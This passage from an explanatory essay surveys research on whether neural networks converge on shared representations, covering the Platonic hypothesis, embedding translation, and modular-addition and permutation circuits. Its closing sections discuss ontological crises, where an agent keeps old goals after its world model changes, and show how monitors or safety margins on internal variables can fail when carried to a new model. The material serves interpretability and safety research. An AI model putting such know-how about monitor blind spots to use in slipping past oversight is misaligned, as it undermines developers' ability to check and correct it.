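- A bias to simplicity: deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think the tendency grows with size.

These are arguments rather than experimental results. The capacity argument assumes that a single best representation exists, and the task argument applies only to systems that must do many things well. Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems might not converge.

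They also describe a simplified world in which convergence is provable. Every event in it has exactly one image and exactly one caption, and a model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from those that don't. Under some further conditions, the dot product of the vectors for events a and b becomes, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

This number measures how much more often the two events occur together than chance would predict, so it is log 4 if they occur together four times as often. The images and captions refer to the same events, so both models arrive at the same kernel. But real images and captions do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

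Critics have questioned what representations are supposed to converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models have similar structure but rejects the Platonic explanation, on the grounds that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the shared object is.

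### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

If two models arrange the same kind of text in the same shape, matching the shapes should be enough to translate between the models' vectors, without knowing which vectors correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this the strong Platonic representation hypothesis in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They limit it to models that have the same objective and type of input but differ in data and design.

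Jha and colleagues' translator, vec2vec, maps the vectors of two text-embedding models into a common space and back out. They trained it on a million passages for each model, with no passage in common. The training had three main goals: a second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, translating a vector there and back should recover the original, and translation should preserve the similarities between vectors.

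They tested the translators on unseen passages in batches of 8,192, counting how often a translated vector was closer to the correct target than to any other. Across 20 combinations of five models, this happened 82% to 100% of the time. Six are weak evidence, because three of the models derive from the language model BERT and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. But the success rates for the other 14 are impressive, because their untranslated vectors almost never matched.

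Jha and colleagues also tried the same translators on medical records, where the 14 combinations succeeded only 1% to 60% of the time. Success rates for translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, ranged from almost 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. The results are good evidence that text models can share enough structure for translation, but not that a typical attempt will succeed.

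### Neighbours, distances and chance agreement

Larger models might appear to agree more for reasons unrelated to what they learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons. First, measures such as CKA give positive scores even to unrelated data, and these scores rise when the vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of samples. Second, deeper models have more combinations of layers to compare, so the best combination is more likely to score well by chance.

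Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then searching again for the best combination of layers. They repeated this many times and set a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then replaced the original score s with (s − t)/(1 − t), or with zero if s was below t. For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

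Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between agreement and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that models converge on local relationships, meaning which inputs are neighbours, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the contrast between local and global measures is misleading, because the two kinds also differ in whether exact distances matter. They devised a global measure that does not compare exact distances. For each model, it connects all 1,024 points using the shortest possible total length of links, and it then counts the links that two models share. After the same correction for chance, this score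 also tended to rise with model size, and it closely tracked the nearest-neighbour score across the 204 pairs (rank correlation 0.968).

You and colleagues then gave less credit for shared neighbours and links if the models disagreed about the distances between the inputs. Both scores kept more than 80% of their value under a mild penalty, but only 5.8% and 5.5% under a strict one. Some fall was inevitable, because the strict penalty removes nearly two-thirds of the credit for a 1% difference in distance. The improvement with model size also faded as the penalty became stricter, which is more informative. Larger models agree better about which inputs belong together, but there is much less sign that they are converging on the same distances.

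The local result does not hold for every kind of data. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) reports strong global agreement but weak agreement between neighbours in models trained by contrasting matching and non-matching examples. Agreement between time series and text was weakest at every model size, but it improved most consistently with scale.

### Newer models and better captions

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) challenged the remaining evidence from neighbours. According to the summary in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026), the trend that Huh and colleagues found on the Wikipedia images did not continue in newer language models. The score also fell as the collection of images grew when the number of neighbours was fixed at ten, but it remained stable when the number was fixed at 1% of the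 collection.

In a collection of a million images, 1% is 10,000 neighbours, so a stable score requires only that broad groups match. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) also supports this interpretation, because it found that the relations between clusters matched much better across images and text than the arrangement of items within each cluster.

Herbst and colleagues repeated the comparison with 21 language models and found that the results depended heavily on the captions. With the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46. With detailed captions written by people, it was 0.66, and shortening these to a tenth of their length lowered it only to 0.59. Clear captions therefore seem to matter more than long ones. Agreement also correlated with scores on science questions, but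 not significantly with scores on mathematics problems.

Their baselines help with the question that Huh and colleagues left open:

| Models compared | Share of neighbours in common |
|---|---|
| Vision and language, Wikipedia captions | about 0.14 at best |
| Vision and language, cleaner captions | above 0.3 |
| Two vision models, or two language models | about 0.5 |

With clean captions, separately trained vision and language models agreed more closely than the image and text halves of CLIP, which was trained to match images with text. But they agreed much less than two models of the same kind, which themselves shared only about half of their nearest neighbours.

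Some of the remaining gap may come from the captions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a single caption describes a scene only partly, so two models could represent the scene identically and still get an imperfect score. It proposes using several descriptions of the same scene to estimate this noise and correct for it.

Two papers from October 2026 disagree about whether the gap will close. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which models trained on different kinds of input learn the same representation up to a rotation, so that the distance between any two inputs' representations would be the same in each model. It also reports that a text model with 109 million weights agreed with vision models better (0.184) than Qwen2.5, a language model with 72 billion weights, did (0.154). The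 small model had a different training objective, so increasing size is evidently not the only way to increase agreement.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that the data themselves prevent any linear map from aligning existing vision and language representations, and that larger models will not fix this. They connect the misalignment to mistakes models make when combining images and text. The theorem assumes that both kinds of data depict the same world and that each training pair shows the same state of it. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far real images and text meet those assumptions.

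### Variables, distances and steps

Matching distances do not show that two networks have learned the same concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal signal responds to cats and also, in poor light, to small dogs, it might stand for "cat" and sometimes be wrong, or it might stand for "cat or small dog" and always be right. Correlations can't show which interpretation is correct, and the paper suggests examining how a system uses its representations in tasks.

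Two agents can represent the same variable but differ in the distances between its values. One agent might store a temperature and another its logarithm. Each number can be computed from the other, but only the first agent stores 10, 20 and 30 degrees as equally spaced values.

The natural latents theorem relates one agent's variable to another's, and the similarity scores compare one network's state at one layer with another network's state. None of the claims concerns the steps a network takes to get from one variable or layer to the next.

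| Claim | What it says is shared | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction hypothesis | Summaries of physical systems | Variables |
| Natural latents theorem | A variable that one agent can compute from another's | Variables |
| Platonic representation hypothesis | Similarities between pairs of inputs | Distances |
| Strong Platonic hypothesis (Jha and colleagues) | Enough geometry to translate without matched examples | Distances |
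| Aristotelian hypothesis (Gröger and colleagues) | Which inputs are neighbours | Order of distances, not their size |
| None of the above | The operations that lead from input to output | Steps |

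## What differing mechanisms imply for those claims

The convergence claims are not about the steps of a computation, but each step produces the variables that the next one uses. The objection is that if training does not determine the steps even for addition, we should not assume that separately trained systems divide up the whole world in the same way.

In 2023, critics of the natural abstractions research cited the permutation networks of Chughtai and colleagues, and the 100 copies of BERT that generalized differently, as evidence against strong forms of universality. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues defend universality, but they write that if small networks can learn unrelated circuits for one task, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for the same task, and researchers would have little hope of finding common patterns.

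The variation also occurs outside arithmetic. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) studied networks that process a sequence one step at a time and keep a running internal state. Training networks with identical hyperparameters produced qualitatively different solutions. Their outputs matched on the kind of input used in training, but differences appeared on inputs outside that range.

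A 2024 post, *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues from thought experiments that shared concepts come almost entirely from similarities between the systems that share them, rather than from the world. In one example, two programs play a game by flipping pixels between black and white on a six-by-six grid. The first earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, and the second for a white rim and a black square in the middle. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably use the concept "top half" and the second the concept "rim", although they work with the same pixels. The post concludes that systems need similar senses, environments, constraints and goals to arrive at similar concepts.

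Modular addition networks that differ only in their random seed are alike in all four respects but still learn different frequencies, so similarity between systems is not always enough to infer identical mechanisms either.

The objection doesn't depend on whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm, because both sides of that dispute accept that networks learn different sets of frequencies and that some designs keep a torus where others flatten it to a disc. The objection implies that anyone who relies on a shared ontology needs evidence about the particular systems involved, but it doesn't prove that ontologies differ.

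### Different names and different contents

One reply is that the clock and pizza algorithms share their variables, since both start with numbers on a circle and differ only in what they do next. This reply applies to the networks with circular embeddings, but many others solved the task without them.

This reply can still hold when two networks with one circle each use different frequencies. If the modulus is prime, renaming the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so the two networks have the same variable under different names.

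However, real networks use several circles, and a renaming multiplies all their frequencies by the same number (modulo 113 here). One of Nanda and colleagues' transformers used the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 31, 45, 49 and 52. No renaming turns one set into the other. For instance, multiplying by 72 takes 2 to 31, but it takes 9 to 83, which traces the same circle as 30, and 30 is not in the other set. There are 367,290 ways to choose four of the 56 frequencies, and renaming can turn each choice into at most 55 others, so the choices fall into at least 6,559 groups that no renaming connects.

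Whether these networks have different ontologies depends on which convergence claim is at issue. A number's position on any of the circles identifies it completely, so each network's variables can be computed from another's, which is the kind of agreement the natural latents theorem is about. The Platonic hypothesis concerns similarities between inputs, and these can differ completely between networks. On a circle of frequency 1, the ten nearest neighbours of 50 are the other numbers from 45 to 55. On a circle of frequency 14, they are 10, 18, 26, 34, 42, 58, 66, 74, 82 and 90. The lists don't overlap, so two ideal one-circle networks with these frequencies would score zero on a test of shared neighbours, even though each one's variables can be computed exactly from the other's.

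If the modulus is not prime, even single circles of different frequencies can carry different information. Modulo 118, which is 2 × 59, a circle of frequency 1 determines the number. A circle of frequency 2 determines only the number's remainder modulo 59, and one of frequency 59 determines only whether the number is odd or even, and renaming cannot add the information these two circles lack.

Permutations are a harder case for the reply. In S5, the sign representation takes only two values, however the permutations are named, while the standard representation distinguishes all 120. Renaming can't turn any of the other representations into one another either. Every renaming of S5 that preserves composition just renumbers the five objects, which doesn't change how many of them a permutation leaves in place, or any other character. (The permutations of six objects have an extra kind of renaming,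 which exchanges single swaps with sets of three simultaneous swaps, so some of their representations do match.) Two S5 networks that learn different representations therefore differ in content.

A defender could answer that the standard representation contains the sign implicitly. The sign of a permutation is the determinant of its 4 × 4 matrix, a sum of 24 terms that each multiply four entries. So a network that stores only the standard representation has enough information to work out whether a permutation is even or odd. But researchers usually look for concepts with linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of a network's activity. Chughtai and colleagues point out that different representations occupy directions at right angles to each other, so a linear probe on the 16 matrix entries would explain none of the variation in sign.

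This happened in one of their networks for six objects, which never learned the sign. A linear probe for the sign should work on the embeddings of most of their permutation networks and fail on this one, though nobody appears to have tried it. The example also illustrates a gap that the 2023 critics identified in the theory of natural abstractions. Results about information can guarantee that one system's concept is a function of another's, but the function may be too complicated to use. An encrypted message is an extreme case, because it contains the same information as the original but is impractical to read without the key.

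### The level of agreement that matters

McCracken and colleagues account for the apparent diversity by treating the known mechanisms as versions of one more abstract template. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ask whether universality might mean that networks learn either a universal shape or a linear projection of it. On this view, the torus is the universal shape for modular addition, and the pizza algorithm's disc is one of its projections.

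If the only variable is the sum, however, agreement is guaranteed and therefore uninformative. The natural latents theorem gives the same result for this task. Let one observation be the question (a, b) and the other the correct answer c. The answer is a natural latent because either observation determines it and it accounts for everything they share. Any variable that accounts for everything the question and answer share must therefore determine the sum. The theorem guarantees nothing about frequencies, midpoints or any other intermediate variable.

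The two inputs also share no information when a and b are chosen independently, as in the full table. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is about physical systems in which many distant parts carry the same information, like the patches of a turning gear. It makes no prediction about which frequencies a network will use for modular addition, so the differences between networks are weak evidence against it. They are stronger evidence against the broader expectation that training on the same data produces the same internal variables.

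McCracken and colleagues' template is more specific than the claim that the networks compute a sum, because it requires circles and coarse comparisons. But it doesn't specify the variables in the middle of the computation. The table compares three possible shapes at the neurons' inputs, for one frequency modulo 59.

| Shape | Distinct states | What a state determines |
|---|---|---|
| Circle (ideal clock) | 59 | The sum |
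| Disc (pizza) | 1,770 | The two inputs, but not their order |
| Torus (concatenating network) | 3,481 | The two inputs in order |

Each shape in the table contains all the information in the shapes above it and more. A researcher can work out the sum from a point on the disc, but can't work out the distance between the inputs from the sum. That distance is a variable in the disc and the torus, but not in the ideal clock's circle.

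For the same reason, the proposal about linear projections needs another condition before it can support a claim about ontology. A projection can discard a variable. For example, one projection of the torus keeps the circle for a but loses b, which would make addition impossible. Even if the proposal covers only projections that still let the network answer correctly, it allows one network to represent the order of its inputs and another not to.

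How much agreement is enough depends on what it is used for. Wentworth hoped to direct an AI system using concepts it shares with people, which requires finding a concept inside the system and knowing what will happen if someone changes it. The agreement therefore has to extend beyond the final answer to the variables that people read and edit, but it doesn't have to cover every neuron.

### Whether harder tasks remove the variation

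Defenders can also argue that small networks are the wrong systems for testing the hypothesis. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that systems will converge only if training rewards fairly general abilities and the systems actually acquire them. Narrower systems will use only some of the natural abstractions. The commenter accepts that the hypothesis would be false if general systems with different goals or constraints failed to converge, but expects convergence because a system could manage without natural abstractions only by using vastly more computation or data.

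The toy networks fit quite well with the argument that networks tend to learn the algorithm that needs the fewest resources. By symmetry, every frequency modulo 113 needs the same resources, and the choice among frequencies varies from seed to seed. In S5, the standard representation needs fewer neurons than the equally large "standard × sign" representation, and networks learn it more often. Variation shrinks when one alternative needs fewer resources, so convergence in a larger task would depend on how often the alternatives need the same amount.

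According to the same comment, the claim that natural abstractions are discrete applies to narrow systems too. Frequencies and irreducible representations are discrete, and trained neurons mostly end up with one of them rather than an arbitrary mixture. The way networks combine their inputs is less discrete. Zhong and colleagues found that their measurements change quickly but continuously between the pizza and clock algorithms, and neurons' preferred inputs can match exactly, roughly or not at all. The evidence from small networks therefore supports discreteness more strongly for the frequencies and representations they store than for how they process them.

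*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for the effect of difficulty. It builds on an informal idea from Cao and Yamins in 2024 that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike in important respects. Its theorems show that a linear map must relate the internal representations of two networks if both use ReLU, or a smooth version of it, and are minimal solutions to hard tasks. An earlier theorem by Nayebi established only that some invertible map exists. Linearity matters for finding concepts because a linear probe for one network would have a counterpart in the other.

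Modular addition shows how much the theorem's conclusion depends on its conditions. Two networks that each use a single circle, one with frequency 1 and the other with frequency 2, can be equally small and answer every question correctly, but no linear map turns one circle into the other. So either addition is not a hard task in the theorem's sense, or these networks are not minimal. The networks in most experiments are certainly larger than they need to be, as are many practical ones, so it's unclear how closely the theorem describes them.

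Experiments on recurrent networks give some support to the idea that tasks constrain solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that the group of neurons associated with the theta rhythm remained largely independent of the others across training runs, while the relations among the groups for three other rhythms varied. The paper suggests that the task constrains the theta group more tightly. If so, the task can determine one part of a network while other parts can vary between runs, and a single training run would not show which parts are which.

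*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes tasks from neuroscience on which separately trained networks collapse to effectively the same minimal solution. The paper treats this as a problem because researchers use such networks to generate hypotheses about the brain. It cites a study in which a large population of networks trained on one decision task covered only a small part of the range of solutions that would fit the neural data. Agreement among artificial networks is therefore poor evidence that they agree with brains. Wentworth's hypothesis makes separate claims about whether different minds converge and whether their concepts are compatible with human ones, and evidence for one need not support the other.

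Number representations in language models may be the best example of broader training settling a choice that modular addition leaves open. Kantamneni and Tegmark found circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1. The obvious explanation is that people write numbers in base ten. Renaming every number a to 14a would preserve a table of modular sums, but it would break the patterns in ordinary text, where 99 comes before 100 and prices end in 99.

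This supports the case for convergence, since richer data made some circles more useful than others. It also supports critics who attribute the similarity of current models to their shared training on human writing and photographs rather than to the structure of the world. Base ten is a human convention, and a model trained on the writings of a civilization that counted in twelves would presumably use circles with other periods to represent the same quantities. Both models could still share a representation of size, since size does not depend on notation.

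A direct test would add tasks one at a time. Researchers could train many networks on modular addition alone, then train others of the same design to also identify the larger of two numbers. The second task breaks the symmetry between frequencies, because renaming the numbers changes their order. If training on more tasks removes variation, the networks' sets of frequencies and their intermediate variables should both become more alike with each added task. If only the frequencies converge, then adding tasks affects what networks store more than how they use it.

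The same comparison would have to work at larger scales before we could learn much about language models from it. The evidence on scale is mixed so far. Bigger models tend to be more alike in which inputs they represent as neighbours, but Bali and colleagues found that middle-layer attention heads varied more between seeds in deeper models. When Exoo and colleagues embedded addition in a larger task, the network added in much the same way as before, but they analysed only one run in detail. None of these studies varied the number of tasks while keeping everything else fixed.

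### Carrying a goal from one network to another

The practical importance of shared variables is clearest when a goal is defined in terms of them. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is defined in terms of the world model it uses to predict the results of its actions. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the agent must resolve it before it can plan towards its goals.

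Suppose an agent models the world with a single quantity called heaviness and aims to store as much of it as possible. The agent then adopts Newton's physics, where heaviness could correspond to either mass or weight. At any one place on Earth, mass and weight rank all possible stores in the same order. But moving a store to the Moon leaves its mass unchanged and cuts its weight to about a sixth, so the old goal does not determine whether the agent should object to the move.

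An agent that could never abandon its original model would avoid the crisis, but it would have to fit every later discovery into that model's terms. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* page warns that an advanced system might keep applying its old goals after its model changes, which in the worst case could threaten human survival. It adds that the change might go undetected until something went wrong.

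Developers face a similar problem when they train a new model. If a monitor or safety control refers to a variable inside the old model, they have to find its counterpart in the new one. The clock and pizza algorithms are simple enough to show what would carry over. The following examples are inferences from the ideal formulas, with one circle per network and p = 7, not results from trained networks.

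A probe that reads the input numbers from one network would also work on the other once its outputs are renamed. Suppose the clock has frequency 1, the pizza has frequency 3, and a linear map has lined up their circles. The clock's probe reads each number as the number of intervals round the circle at which it lies. In the pizza network, 2 lies six intervals round, so the probe reads it as 6. Multiplying by 5 corrects this and every other reading. Here, 5 × 6 = 30, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by the modulus.

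An intervention on the middle step would not carry over so easily, even if both networks had frequency 1. Turning the clock's combined point by one interval, or 51.4°, raises its answer by one. For 2 + 4, the answer changes from 6 to 0 (7 modulo 7). Turning the pizza's midpoint by the same angle changes its answer from 6 to 1, because the network doubles the angle afterwards. Someone who knew about the doubling could correct for it by turning the midpoint half as far.

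Differences in strength are harder to correct. Suppose engineers have checked that the clock tolerates a push of length 0.2 in any direction. Its combined points all lie at distance 1 from the centre, so the push turns them by at most 11.5°. The answer changes only if the point turns by more than half an interval, or 25.7°, so the clock is safe for every pair of inputs. The pizza also passes this test when the two inputs are equal, because doubling 11.5° gives only 23°. But for 0 + 3, the midpoint is just 0.22 from the centre. A push to the right moves it from (0.05, 0.22) to (0.25, 0.22), at an angle of about 41°. Doubling that gives 82°, and the nearest answer is 2 instead of 3. A safety margin measured on one network would be wrong for the other, and a test with equal inputs would not reveal the error.

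Edits may transfer between trained transformers better than these formulas imply. Models A and B both have the pizza's disc at their neurons' inputs, so an edit to the disc in one might also work in the other, although the side products of attention in Model B could interfere.

The difference between a torus and a disc would still matter. Suppose that a monitor on a network that concatenates its embeddings raises an alarm whenever the first input is larger than the second. It can detect this from the torus, where 2 + 4 and 4 + 2 are separate points. In a network that adds its embeddings, both pairs land on the same point of the disc, so the monitor can't distinguish them there. The two inputs are still separate in the embeddings, so the developers could move the monitor to that earlier stage. But they would need to know where in the new network the distinction disappears, and they couldn't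 learn that from the fact that both networks add perfectly.
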